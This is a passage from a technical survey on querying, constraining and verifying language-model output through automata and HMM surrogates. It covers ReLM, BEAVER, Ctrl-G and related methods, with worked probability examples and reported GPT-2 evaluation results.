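The equations are short because all prefixes that lead to the same state have the same distribution over continuations, whereas in a neural network every prefix can have a different one. Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, compare the computation needed to find the probability that a given symbol appears K steps from now. With V symbols, a Markov chain, in which the next symbol depends only on the current one, needs about K · V² operations, while a neural network needs about V^(K−1) evaluations. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and K = 4, that is about 10¹⁴ runs of the network.

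The simplest substitute is to sample texts and count the matches. With 1,000 strings from the two-state example, the typical error for bb is 0.0085, or 11% of the true probability. A one-in-a-million pattern would need about 86 million strings for the same relative accuracy.

Boyd and colleagues reduce wasted samples by sampling only sequences that fit the query. At each step they remove the symbols that the query rules out, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, and draw the next symbol. To correct for the rescaling, they use a form of importance sampling, weighting each sequence by its original probability divided by its probability under the restricted sampling.

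Suppose the query is whether the third symbol of the two-state example is b. The restricted sampler cannot stop during the first two steps and must emit b at the third. It produces abb with probability 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234, while the original model starts with abb with probability 0.015, so the weight is 0.015 / 0.234 = 0.064. The weights average 0.129, the correct probability. Their variance is about 36 times lower than that of plain counting, so the method needs about 36 times fewer samples.

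Beam search is an alternative that keeps only the most likely partial sequences at each step. The total probability of the matches it finds is a lower bound, because the omitted matches can only add to it. The bound is close if a few sequences have most of the probability, but language is rarely that predictable. Boyd and colleagues used GPT-2 to estimate the probability that a given token would next appear at the fourth step. With on the order of a thousand model evaluations, the median error was 82% for beam search and 13% for importance sampling. On four datasets with 29 to 98 symbols, the best method was a hybrid that adds up the probabilities of the sequences beam search finds and estimates the rest by sampling.

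A search can also provide an upper bound if it records finished texts that don't match. For bb in the two-state example, 231 queries are enough to follow every unresolved prefix for ten symbols. By then, matching prefixes have a total probability of 0.077 and unresolved ones 0.023, so the answer lies between 0.077 and 0.100. In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compute such bounds for large language models with a program of the same name, which always extends the most likely unfinished text first. An analyst can use these bounds to check whether a probability meets a requirement.

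### How ReLM runs a regular expression

*Validating Large Language Models with ReLM* (Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis, 2022) describes a program, ReLM, that searches a language model's output for matches to a regular expression without extracting an automaton from the model. The user supplies the expression, the model, a sampling rule such as top-k and a method for exploring the matches. ReLM then returns matching texts that the model can produce under that rule.

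One ReLM query concerns George Washington's date of birth. A multiple-choice test with four dates is too easy if only one has a plausible year. Free answers are hard to mark, because "this day in 1732" and "a farm" are both reasonable ways to continue "George Washington was born on". ReLM instead searches all completions that consist of a month, a day and a year. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, ranked July 4, 1732 first. The correct date, February 22, 1732, was among its ten most likely answers.

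A regular expression describes characters, but GPT-2 processes tokens, so ReLM first converts the character automaton into a token automaton. Wherever a path through the automaton spells a token, ReLM adds a direct transition for that token from the start of the path to its end. For example, the character automaton for "The" has one path, T-h-e. GPT-2 also has the tokens "Th", "he" and "The", so the token automaton has four paths: T-h-e, Th-e, T-he and The. A word of n letters can have up to 2^(n−1) encodings, but the automaton stores them all in n + 1 states.

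GPT-2's tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, always produces one of these paths, called the canonical encoding. For "The", this is the single-token path. Users can restrict a query to canonical encodings or allow all encodings.

ReLM can explore the token automaton in two ways. One is shortest-path traversal, which returns the most likely matches first, using the same lengths as in the bb example. Unlike in that example, the search must keep two prefixes apart even if they reach the same state of the pattern, because GPT-2 may continue them differently. Top-k sampling limits the growth of the search. With k = 40, at most 40 tokens can follow each prefix, and ReLM can skip every text that begins with a prefix the sampling rule excludes.

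Random traversal estimates how often different matches occur. If the prompt is itself a pattern, ReLM draws a prompt uniformly and then samples a continuation from the model that fits the pattern. To make the draw uniform, ReLM weights each transition by the number of prompts that can be reached through it. If the possible prompts are "a", "b", "bb" and "bbb", ReLM selects "a" a quarter of the time, whereas choosing the first letter by a fair coin toss would select it half the time.

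Users can also widen a pattern to include every string that is one edit away from a match. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character.

### Four tests on GPT-2

To test for memorised training data, Kuchnik and colleagues searched GPT-2 XL for web addresses and checked whether each one led to a working page. With shortest-path traversal, 27% of ReLM's attempts produced a valid address. Ordinary sampling with a 64-token limit reached 25%, but each attempt took 48 times as long. With a limit of eight tokens or fewer, more than 90% of samples were duplicates, and at most 3% of attempts gave a new valid address. ReLM found valid addresses 15 times as fast as the best sampling setting, a 16-token limit.

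The test for gender bias used sentences that began "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in" and ended with one of ten fields, such as medicine or engineering. The researchers drew 5,000 samples for each gender. With canonical encodings and the start of the sentence as a prompt, GPT-2 XL associated women more with medicine, social sciences and art, and men more with computer science, information systems and engineering. A statistical test gave a probability of about 10⁻²²⁹ for differences this large arising by chance.

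When the query allowed all encodings and left out the prompt, most samples named art regardless of gender, and the chance probability rose to about 10⁻¹⁸. Kuchnik and colleagues traced this to the word "trained", which the sampler encoded non-canonically ten times as often as canonically. After the non-canonical encoding, GPT-2 XL favoured words beginning with "art", including "artificial", and the query counted their first letters as a match. The result therefore reflects how the query treats tokens as well as what the model associates with men and women.

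To test for toxic language, the researchers took 2,807 sentences from The Pile, a large public collection of training text, each containing one of six insults. They used the text before the insult as a prompt and checked whether GPT-2 XL could produce the insult under top-40 sampling. Standard practice, with canonical encodings and no edits, succeeded for 27% or 37% of the prompts, depending on which prompts are counted. ReLM succeeded for 91% when it allowed all encodings and one edit. Some of these successes were false, because an edit can turn an insult into a harmless word. The figures also show only that the model could produce the insult, which may still be very unlikely.

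The last test used LAMBADA, a dataset of passages whose final word the model has to predict. Each version of the query restricts the permitted answers in a different way. These are the shares of correct answers for the first 500 passages:

| Restriction on the answer | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 (small) |
|---|---|---|
| Any word | 41.6% | 27% |
| Only words from the passage | 56.6% | 43% |
| Text must end after the word | 65% | 46.4% |
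| Text must end, and no common words such as "it" | 71% | 52.2% |

The gain of almost 30 points for GPT-2 XL comes entirely from the patterns, since the model stayed the same. Without the requirement to end the text, GPT-2 XL sometimes gave the first word of a longer phrase or only part of a word. Two researchers who word the same benchmark task differently can therefore reach very different conclusions about one model.

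### The 2025 replication

Adamson and Song (2025), in *Replicating ReLM Results*, repeated three of the four tests, leaving out toxicity. ReLM found valid web addresses about ten times as fast as ordinary sampling, compared with 15 times in the original test. They suspect the difference arose because they used 1,000 addresses instead of 10,000. They also accepted addresses that redirect to another page, which the original test did not.

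The first three addresses in ReLM's list of results all belong to Pinterest, and two of them differ only by a final slash. ReLM avoids exact duplicates, but it can count several versions of one famous address as separate finds. A model could also build such an address from a well-known name without having memorised a particular document.

On the first 100 LAMBADA passages, the small GPT-2 model scored 35%, 45%, 43% and 48% with the four restrictions. The gain was 13 points, about half the 25 points in the original study. With so few passages, each score has a typical sampling error of about five points, so the small drop at the third step could be due to chance. In the bias test, GPT-2 again linked women with medicine and men with computer science, and the results again changed with the prompt. The replication supports the main findings about ReLM's speed and the effect of restricting answers,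 though with smaller gains. Like the original study, it used GPT-2, so it doesn't show how ReLM performs on newer models.

### One text, several token sequences

The bias test shows why an analyst must decide which token sequences to count. A model's full probability for a text is the sum of the probabilities of all the token sequences that encode it, but most programs compute only the probability of the canonical encoding. This is often a good approximation because models train on canonical encodings. Kuchnik and colleagues found that about 3% of GPT-2's unprompted samples, and 2% of GPT-2 XL's, were not canonical.

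In *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (2023), Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues estimated the full sum over tokenizations for several models and datasets. In most cases the log probability changed by no more than 0.5%, though the change was larger for texts with long, complex words. A change this small can still matter for a pattern query, because a text whose log probability rises from −100 to −99.5 becomes about 1.65 times as likely.

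*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) proves that computing the sum exactly for a network is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. It also finds that the canonical encoding usually has most of the probability, but that the full sum is sometimes meaningfully higher. *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (2025) finds that much of the remaining probability belongs to encodings that are almost canonical, so adding those up gives a quick lower bound.

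The full sum over encodings is no harder to compute on an extracted automaton over tokens than any other pattern query. Each state in the token automaton that ReLM builds from a DFA has at most one next state for each token, so this automaton can replace the pattern's DFA in the product. The linear equations then cover all encodings at once. But the extracted automaton must also be accurate for non-canonical sequences, and if it was fitted to ordinary text, its training data may have included few of them.

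To find out how often a model will write a phrase, the analyst needs to include all of the phrase's encodings. For text that a user types, the canonical encoding is enough, since the tokeniser produces no other.

### Learning the model and the pattern together

Carrasco and colleagues extract an automaton only for texts that fit a pattern. A guide automaton blocks symbols that don't fit the pattern, and they apply top-k sampling to the rest. They then learn a PDFA of the combined system. The symbols of this PDFA can be whole phrases, such as "was trained in". GPT-2's probability for a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The learner therefore works with a small alphabet, although GPT-2 has more than 50,000 tokens.

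Blocking gives some symbols probability zero (null probabilities), which complicates the rule for when prefixes can share a state. The earlier congruence compares two prefixes on every continuation, including those the combined system can never produce. Two prefixes may then need separate states because of differences that never appear in generated text. Carrasco and colleagues compare prefixes only on continuations that are possible after both. They also treat two distributions as equivalent only if the same symbols have non-zero probability in each.

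Under top-2 sampling, the two-state example never produces bb, but the DFA for its support needed a third state for prefixes that contain bb. Under the new rule, a PDFA with two states is enough because the learner ignores impossible prefixes.

Omit-Zero is an active learning algorithm like L*, but it stores its results in a tree instead of a table. Each leaf is a prefix that represents a state, and the inner nodes are suffixes that distinguish states. To find the state for a new prefix, the algorithm starts at the root, queries the model on the prefix followed by the suffix at each node, and takes the branch that matches the output. It saves many queries by creating no leaves for impossible prefixes and following no transitions with probability zero.

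Carrasco and colleagues measured Omit-Zero's speed on random PDFAs with ten symbols, with the chance that a symbol has probability zero set to 0.9. At 1,000 states, Omit-Zero was about 24 times faster than the standard learner and about three times faster than a version of that learner whose teacher recognises impossible strings. A pattern that rules out few symbols would probably give a smaller speedup. The learner could also check its result exactly on these random automata, whereas for GPT-2 it has to look for counterexamples by sampling.

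They then applied Omit-Zero to the sentences from ReLM's bias test. They used top-2 sampling and two settings of the tokeniser, one that puts a space before each word and one that doesn't. With the space, "medicine" is a single token. Without it, the tokeniser splits the word into "med", "ic" and "ine". The extracted PDFAs gave these probabilities for the fields:

| Start of the sentence | With a space | Without a space |
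|---|---|---|
| The man was trained in | medicine 0.57, engineering 0.43 | art 0.72, math 0.28 |
| The woman was trained in | medicine 0.65, business 0.35 | art 0.80, engineering 0.20 |

The tokeniser setting changed the results more than the gender did. Without the space, GPT-2 has to continue "trained in" as though the next word were attached to it, which rarely happens in ordinary text. The column with the space is therefore the better guide to GPT-2's associations, and it matches ReLM's finding that medicine is associated more with women. Top-2 sampling keeps only two fields and rescales their probabilities, so the 0.57 in that column is medicine's share of the combined probability of medicine and engineering, not of all ten fields.

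A second experiment tested how well a PDFA reproduces GPT-2's distribution. The guide allowed only digits, and the researchers generated 10,000 decimal numbers between 0 and 1 from GPT-2 and 10,000 from a PDFA that Omit-Zero learned within 30 seconds. Standard statistical tests found no significant difference between the two samples in the numbers or their lengths. This is good evidence of a close match, though samples of this size can miss differences in rare numbers.

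The match was worse when the guide allowed all 994 of GPT-2's numeric tokens, many of which contain several digits. After up to 300 seconds of learning, the PDFA still matched GPT-2 when the researchers sorted the numbers into ten equal intervals, a comparison of only the first digit. With 20 intervals, the tests showed a clear difference between them. So even with about a thousand symbols, the automaton missed detail that a more specific query would depend on.

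Learning the model and pattern together keeps the automaton small, but each new pattern requires a new extraction. The PDFA also shows only how GPT-2 would distribute probability among matching texts, since blocking doesn't give their total probability.

### Queries on newer models

For models from 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly run pattern queries on the network itself. Wadhwa and colleagues used BEAVER to check whether responses contain any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from a former energy company. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including Llama 3.3 and two Qwen3 models, and limited responses to 16 tokens. Sampling reached similar conclusions but needed about 13 times as many runs of the network. BEAVER requires the model's next-token probabilities, and the number of texts it must explore grows quickly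 with their length.

Memorisation tests have also moved from single texts to sets of similar ones. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) defines extraction risk as the total probability of all continuations within a given distance of the original text. In its main example, the model reproduces the exact text with probability 0.1431. Including two close variants raises the total to at least 0.3579, so a test for exact copies would miss more than half of the risk. ReLM's edits describe a similar set of texts, but this paper adds up their probabilities, using beam search to find a lower bound on the sum.

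A diffusion language model starts from noise and refines all positions of a text together, producing a separate distribution for every position at each step. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) uses these distributions to calculate the probability that the text matches a DFA, by multiplying one transition matrix per position. For the pattern `c(a|u)t`, suppose the first position is c with probability 0.7, the second is a with probability 0.3 or u with probability 0.5, and the third is t with probability 0.5. The probability of a match is 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.28. The calculation treats the positions as independent, so it is exact for the current step's distributions but not necessarily for the finished text.

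Even when the model is an automaton, a query can be hard to compute because the pattern requires a very large DFA. The condition that the twentieth symbol from the end is b needs a non-deterministic automaton of only 21 states, but the smallest DFA for it has 2²⁰, or about a million. Using the non-deterministic automaton directly in the product can count a string several times, once for each path that accepts it. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) avoids this problem for HMMs by taking the median of repeated random estimates. With a chosen confidence, the estimated probability of eventually matching the pattern is within a chosen percentage of the HMM's true value after every prefix of a given text. A percentage bound suits rare patterns because the allowed error shrinks with the probability. The bound does not include error from any difference between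 the HMM and the network it imitates.

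## Decoding with the help of an automaton

A language model supplies only probabilities, and a separate program uses them to choose a text, which is called decoding. The program can sample, always take the most likely next token (greedy decoding), or search for the text that is most probable as a whole.

In the two-state example, the most likely symbol in q0 is a, which leads back to q0, so greedy decoding outputs a forever. The most probable string is the empty one (0.2), and the next most probable are b (0.15) and a (0.1). Neither the endless string nor the empty one is typical of the model, whose sampled strings average 2.6 symbols.

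Beam search can also miss the most probable string. With a beam of two, it keeps a (0.5) and b (0.3) after the first step and drops the empty string if finished strings have to compete with unfinished ones. With a beam of three, it keeps the empty string and returns it, because every longer complete string is less probable.

### Finding the most probable string

Finding the most probable string is easy in a PDFA because each string has only one path, so the shortest-path search used for pattern queries also works here. In a non-deterministic automaton, several paths can produce the same string, so the most probable path may not produce the most probable string. Suppose an automaton starts in one of three states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The first state emits a and stops, and the other two emit b and stop. The most probable path produces a, but the most probable string is b, with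 probability 0.6.

This example is small enough to check by hand, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the length of the string. *Finding the Most Probable String and the Consensus String* (de la Higuera and Oncina, 2011) explains that finding the most probable string is NP-hard for probabilistic automata and undecidable for automata with general weights. *Computing the Most Probable String with a Probabilistic Finite State Machine* (de la Higuera and Oncina, 2013) gives an exact algorithm that takes time polynomial in 1/p, where p is the probability of the best string. This is practical when p is high. If p is 0.2, at most five prefixes of any given length can have a probability of 0.2 or more, and a search can ignore the rest. But a text of 100 tokens that each have probability 0.3 has a total probability of about 10⁻⁵², so the bound does not help for long texts.

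In practice, programs often use only the most probable path. *Regular expressions for decoding of neural network outputs* (Strauß, Leifert and colleagues, 2016) does this for handwriting recognition. The network gives a probability for each character at each position along a line of writing, and many paths through these positions can spell the same word. The decoder searches for the best path that fits a regular expression, such as a keyword with a space before it. Strauß and colleagues argue that one path usually dominates, and that the approximation is most likely to fail when the expression doesn't match what the writer wrote. The approximation then makes a low probability even lower, which does little harm. The decoder needs no surrogate because the network's probabilities at one position don't depend on the characters chosen at the others, whereas a language model's probabilities depend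 on earlier choices.

A recurrent language model also processes each string in only one way, yet finding its most probable string is harder than for any probabilistic automaton. Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such model, whether some string has a probability above a given threshold c. Their proof, like the one about equivalence, uses a network that simulates a Turing machine. Every string has a probability below 0.12 if the machine never halts, but if it halts after T steps, the string of 3T − 5 a's has a probability of at least 0.25.

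If a network is consistent, meaning that the probabilities of its finite strings sum to 1, the problem of finding its most probable string is decidable. The same kind of string-by-string search that Marzouk and de la Higuera use to compare two models will find it, but no computable function of the network's size limits how long that string can be. If the search covers only strings of polynomial length, the problem is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can come arbitrarily close to the best probability. Chen and colleagues see this as some justification for using greedy and beam search.

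### Masking and conditioning

Many applications need text that fits a pattern, such as a database query with correct syntax or a sentence that contains certain words. One solution is masking, which removes every token after which the text could no longer fit the pattern and rescales the rest, as Boyd and colleagues' restricted sampler does. Another is conditioning, which samples from the model's own distribution over the texts that fit. It weights each token x by the look-ahead probability, the chance that the finished text will fit the pattern if x comes next:

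P(x | prefix, pattern) ∝ P(x | prefix) · P(pattern | prefix followed by x)

Suppose the two-state example must generate a string that contains bb. At the start, the string cannot end, but both a and b can lead to bb. Masking therefore removes only the end symbol and divides the remaining probabilities, 0.5 for a and 0.3 for b, by their sum. The probability of a becomes 0.625 and that of b becomes 0.375.

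To condition on the string containing bb, the decoder weights each first symbol's probability by the chance that bb will occur after that choice. The pattern query gave this chance as 3/38 from q0, the state after a, and 5/38 from q1, the state after b. The weights are 0.5 × 3/38 for a and 0.3 × 5/38 for b. Both equal 1.5/38, so each symbol gets probability 0.5. The model is less likely to begin with b, but a string that begins with b is more likely to contain bb.

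The two methods differ more after a b. Masking rescales the probabilities in q1 to 0.8 for a and 0.2 for b. Under conditioning, the weight of a is 0.4 × 3/38, while b completes the pattern at once and keeps its full weight of 0.1. The probabilities are then 0.24 for a and 0.76 for b. Masking takes 18.3 symbols on average to complete bb, compared with 3.9 for conditioning. Masking always produces a string that fits the pattern if generation ends, but it produces long strings far too often.

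Masking can also fail to produce a valid string within a length limit. In the example, it completes bb within ten symbols only 42% of the time. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, describe the same failure in JSON, a common data format with nested braces. A model can keep opening braces, each of which the mask allows, until it has no tokens left to close them. To their knowledge, the widely used masking tools Outlines and XGrammar, and the masking in OpenAI's programming interface, don't guarantee a valid result within a token limit.

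Their remedy, globally constrained decoding, also removes tokens that leave too little room to complete the pattern. The program works backwards from the accepting states to find which states can reach one in exactly the number of tokens that remain. This guarantees valid output but doesn't make it natural. With a limit of ten symbols, 65% of the example's outputs would have no bb in their first eight symbols, and the mask would then force the missing b's. By comparison, only 6% of the strings containing bb that the model produces on its own have no bb in their first eight symbols.

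*Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) gives an English example of this. The task was to write a sentence ending in "in the park". A masking tool called guidance let the model write about something else and then attached the phrase to the end. The paper's conditioning method, Ctrl-G, produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

### Looking ahead with a hidden Markov model

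To condition the output, the decoder needs a look-ahead probability for every candidate token at every step. It can compute these probabilities on an automaton by solving a few linear equations, but a neural network has no comparable shortcut. Conditioning therefore requires a surrogate on which they are easy to compute.

Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, use an HMM for this in a method called GeLaTo. The neural network still supplies the next-token probabilities, and the HMM only estimates the chance of fitting the pattern. Ctrl-G extends the method to any pattern that a DFA can describe:

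1. Sample texts from the language model and train an HMM to give them as high a probability as possible. This minimises the KL divergence from the language model's distribution to the HMM's.
2. Write the pattern as a DFA over tokens.
3. For every pair of an HMM state and a DFA state, and every number of remaining tokens, compute the probability that the text will fit the pattern.
4. While generating, multiply the network's probability for each token by the HMM's look-ahead probability, rescale, and draw the next token.

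The third step is a dynamic programme that works backwards from the end of the text. Let n be the maximum length, with shorter texts padded to n tokens. Write f(t, z, s) for the chance of fitting the pattern when, after t tokens, the HMM is in state z and the DFA in state s. Then

f(n, z, s) = 1 if s is accepting, and 0 otherwise

f(t, z, s) = Σ P(z′ | z) · P(x | z′) · f(t + 1, z′, s′)

The sum runs over all next HMM states z′ and all tokens x, and s′ is the state the DFA reaches from s after reading x. During generation, the program tracks the DFA's exact state but has only a probability for each HMM state. The look-ahead probability is therefore the average of f over the HMM states, weighted by those probabilities.

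The same calculation works on the two-state example, where the state is always known. These are the chances that bb appears within a given number of further symbols:

| Symbols left | From q0 | From q1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.118 |
| No limit | 0.079 | 0.132 |

Each row is calculated from the one above it. For example, in q0 with four symbols left, the chance is 0.5 × 0.045 + 0.3 × 0.112 = 0.056. If bb has to appear within the first four symbols, the conditioned decoder starts with b 60% of the time instead of 50%. The look-ahead accounts for the length limit from the start, so the decoder never has to force the pattern at the end.

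For an HMM with h states and a DFA with m transitions, generating n tokens takes time proportional to n · m · h². Tokens that lead from one DFA state to the same next state count as a single transition, which keeps m small despite the large vocabulary. For example, the DFA for texts that contain "gets cold" needs only three states. If a text must contain several phrases, the program takes the product of their DFAs.

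The look-ahead probability is zero whenever no continuation fits the pattern, even if the HMM is inaccurate, so finished text always fits the pattern. Errors in the HMM affect only the choice among valid tokens. Replacing every non-zero look-ahead probability with 1 turns the method back into masking.

### Tasks and scores

Zhang, Dang and colleagues tested GeLaTo mainly on CommonGen, a benchmark in which the model is given three to five words and must write a natural sentence that uses all of them in any form. As the base model, they used GPT-2 large, which they fine-tuned on the benchmark's sentences without giving it the keywords. They then trained an HMM with 4,096 states for 40 rounds, sampling 200,000 new texts from the fine-tuned model for each round.

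GeLaTo included all the required words every time. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human-written sentences, was 29.0 on the test set, compared with 28.6 for NeuroLogic A\*esque, a search method that looks ahead heuristically. With five required words and a beam of 16, GeLaTo took 39 seconds per sentence, compared with 614 for A\*esque.

The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2 to write sentences from given keywords. This model is already trained to use the keywords, so simple multiplication would count the constraint twice. GeLaTo instead takes a weighted geometric mean of the two models' next-token probabilities, with a weight of 0.3 for the HMM. This raised its score to 34.1, while A\*esque scored 28.2. Human readers saw less difference between methods. GeLaTo's average overall rating was 2.60, compared with 2.54 for NADO, which trains a neural network to estimate the look-ahead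 probability.

GeLaTo's algorithm handles only required keywords, and its running time can double with each additional one. Ctrl-G's more general algorithm runs better on graphics processors, which made an HMM with 32,768 states practical. Using GPT-2 large without keyword training, Ctrl-G scored 31.5 on CommonGen and again included every required word. It also filled gaps in short stories using GPT-2 small, without training on that task. When 13% of the text was missing, its BLEU score was 85.4, about the same as the 85.2 of a model trained to fill gaps. When 40% was missing, Ctrl-G scored 57.2 and the trained model 53.8.

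The largest test used TULU2-7B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. Zhang, Kung and colleagues sampled five million texts from it to train an HMM with about two billion parameters. The models had to continue a story or insert a passage into it. In the hardest setting, the text had to contain one to three given phrases and keep to a given number of words. Human raters who did not know these requirements judged the quality on a scale from 1 to 5:

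| Model | Continuation: quality | Continuation: requirements met | Insertion: quality | Insertion: requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2-7B, prompt only | 3.88 | 1% | 2.74 | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.36 | 31% | 2.31 | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 4.26 | 59% | 3.10 | 27% |
| TULU2-7B with Ctrl-G | 3.96 | 100% | 3.59 | 100% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations than Ctrl-G but often broke the requirements. On insertions, Ctrl-G wrote better text and also met the requirements more often. A model that writes from left to right struggles to lead into a fixed passage that comes later. Ctrl-G includes this passage in the pattern, so the HMM guides the text towards it from the first word. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had the requirements only in their prompts, so the comparison shows the benefit of enforcing them. Both models are now old, and the figures don't measure how well current models follow such instructions.

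A smaller experiment used Ctrl-G to help with reasoning. TULU2-7B had left out at least one number from the question on 293 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. Requiring its working to include all the numbers raised its accuracy on those 293 problems from 24.9% to 28.3%, with a majority vote over 16 answers in both cases. The gain is modest, and the model can include a number without using it correctly.

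### What a poor surrogate costs

A poor surrogate still produces text that fits the pattern, but from a distorted distribution. We can measure the distortion on the two-state example by keeping its next-symbol probabilities and taking the look-ahead from one of the approximations introduced earlier. The task is again to write a string that contains bb:

| Source of the look-ahead | b as first symbol | b after a first b | Average symbols until bb |
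|---|---|---|---|
| None (masking) | 0.375 | 0.20 | 18.3 |
| Best one-state automaton for compression | 0.557 | 0.62 | 4.5 |
| Automaton B, slightly wrong in q1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| The example itself | 0.5 | 0.76 | 3.9 |

The one-state automaton gave nearly double the correct answer to the pattern query, but it guides the decoder quite well. If all the look-ahead probabilities are too high by the same factor, the error disappears when the decoder rescales, so only errors in their ratios matter. The one-state automaton overestimates the chance of bb by similar factors, 1.95 from q0 and 2.46 from q1.

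Automaton A fails completely because it never generates two b's in a row. It therefore gives every symbol a look-ahead probability of zero, and the decoder cannot choose a next symbol. More generally, if a surrogate gives a valid text zero probability, the decoder can never write that text. A surrogate for steering should therefore give at least a small probability to every text that might fit a pattern.

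For real models, there is some evidence that a closer surrogate leads to better text. Zhang, Dang and colleagues saved the HMM at several points during training and used each version to steer GPT-2 large. The BLEU score rose as the HMM's fit to GPT-2's samples improved. Ctrl-G, whose HMM had eight times as many states, also scored higher on CommonGen, which is consistent with this.

These scores measure the quality of the text, not its distribution. GeLaTo used beam search, and the story experiment kept the most likely of 128 samples, so neither result shows whether Ctrl-G's samples have the right probabilities. Those probabilities matter little to someone who needs one good sentence, but they matter to anyone who uses the samples to estimate how the model behaves under a constraint.

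Sequential Monte Carlo sampling can correct the distortion. It extends many partial texts in parallel and weights each one to correct for the steering's departure from the target distribution. It then copies texts with high weights and drops those with low ones. As the number of partial texts grows, the output approaches the correct conditional distribution, even if masking does the steering. But poor steering slows this convergence because most texts end up with very low weights. Dang and colleagues steer with the product of an HMM and the pattern's automaton, and report that this needs significantly fewer partial texts than masking on function calls, keyword sentences and database queries.

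If the pattern is a non-deterministic automaton, Dang and colleagues' product counts some texts several times, and the sampling has to correct this distortion too. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* avoids double counting in the look-ahead itself. Before generation starts, its program samples valid endings, working backwards from the last token. It puts the automaton's states in a fixed order and assigns each ending to the first state that can accept it, so an ending with several accepting paths counts only once. The decoder can then reuse the samples for every prefix.

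### Work since 2025

Ctrl-G's HMM is trained on texts that the language model generates without a specific prompt, and it represents the text so far only as a probability for each hidden state. These probabilities may leave out much of the information in a long prompt. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) uses a neural network to predict the distribution over hidden states from the context. The HMM's other parameters stay fixed, so the backward calculation still needs to run only once for each pattern. Predicting a new HMM for each context would make decoding time grow with the square of the text's length.

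Other work handles more kinds of constraint. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses an HMM to estimate whether a text will have a certain style or be safe. No DFA defines these properties, so the method loses the guarantee that comes with a formal pattern. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) replaces the DFA with a deterministic pushdown automaton, whose stack lets it match brackets at any depth. The computation needed for the look-ahead grows with the square of the text's length and in proportion to the height of the stack.

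*Decoupling Task-Solving and Output Formatting in LLM Generation* (2025) uses the same approach to enforce output formats. In *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026), the HMM and DFA steer a model towards chosen patterns of reasoning while it explores during reinforcement learning. *Meta-Ctrl* (2026) applies Ctrl-G to plans for robots. On one planning task in a simulated household, a steered Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters outperformed every model on the benchmark's leaderboard, including GPT-4o and o1-preview. Those competitors date from 2024, so the result doesn't show that a small steered model would beat the best models of 2026.

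## Verifying a network through an extracted automaton

Verification checks whether a model meets a requirement on its own, whereas steering forces its output to fit a pattern. The requirement might be that the model never writes two b's in a row, or that it does so in at most 10% of its texts.

### From a requirement to a counterexample

Model checking is a family of algorithms that decide whether every behaviour of a formal model satisfies a stated property. A neural network is too complicated for most of them, so the analyst checks an extracted automaton, the surrogate, in its place. If the network accepts or rejects strings, or if a sampler determines which strings it can produce, the procedure has four steps:

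1. Write the forbidden strings as a DFA. If the requirement is a DFA for the permitted strings, swap its accepting and non-accepting states.
2. Form the product of this DFA and the surrogate. It accepts the forbidden strings that the surrogate accepts.
3. Search the product for a path from the start to an accepting state. If there is none, the product accepts nothing, and the surrogate meets the requirement.
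4. If there is such a path, run the string it spells on the network.

The fourth step is necessary because the surrogate may be wrong. For the two-state example with top-2 sampling, the first DFA from L* wrongly accepts bbb. A check for strings that contain bb therefore returns bbb, which the sampler cannot produce. This counterexample is spurious because the error is in the surrogate, not the model. After L* corrects the DFA, the product is empty.

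Finding a violation is more conclusive than finding none. If the network accepts a forbidden string, it violates the requirement, even if the surrogate that led to the string is a poor approximation. An empty product proves only that the surrogate has no violations, and the network may still accept a forbidden string that the surrogate rejects. The proof would also hold for the network if the surrogate accepted every string that the network accepts, but querying a finite number of strings cannot establish this.

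### Extracting first and checking afterwards

The simplest approach is to extract the whole automaton first and then check it against the requirement. In an early example, *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction* (2018) used DFAs to look for adversarial samples among strings longer than those in the training data. Two of the network architectures had no such samples, and the others had them to varying degrees.

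An experiment with a cruise controller for cars shows how this approach can mislead. In *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021) trained an LSTM to recognise valid sequences of the controller's actions, and it classified 99.91% of test sequences correctly. The requirement was that after braking, the car could not brake again until the driver had accelerated. Seven extractions finished within 200 seconds, all with DFAs above the size limit, and five of these DFAs violated the requirement. But the network rejected every counterexample. The researchers then generated two million sequences for each of the five DFAs and found no real violation, so the reported violations were probably all false alarms.

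### Checking each hypothesis during learning

Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis proposed black-box checking for finite-state systems in 2002. *Probabilistic Black-Box Checking via Active MDP Learning* (2023) explains that random inputs are an inefficient way to test whether a learned automaton is equivalent to the system. It takes less work to check whether a violation in the automaton also occurs in the system, so black-box checking does that first.

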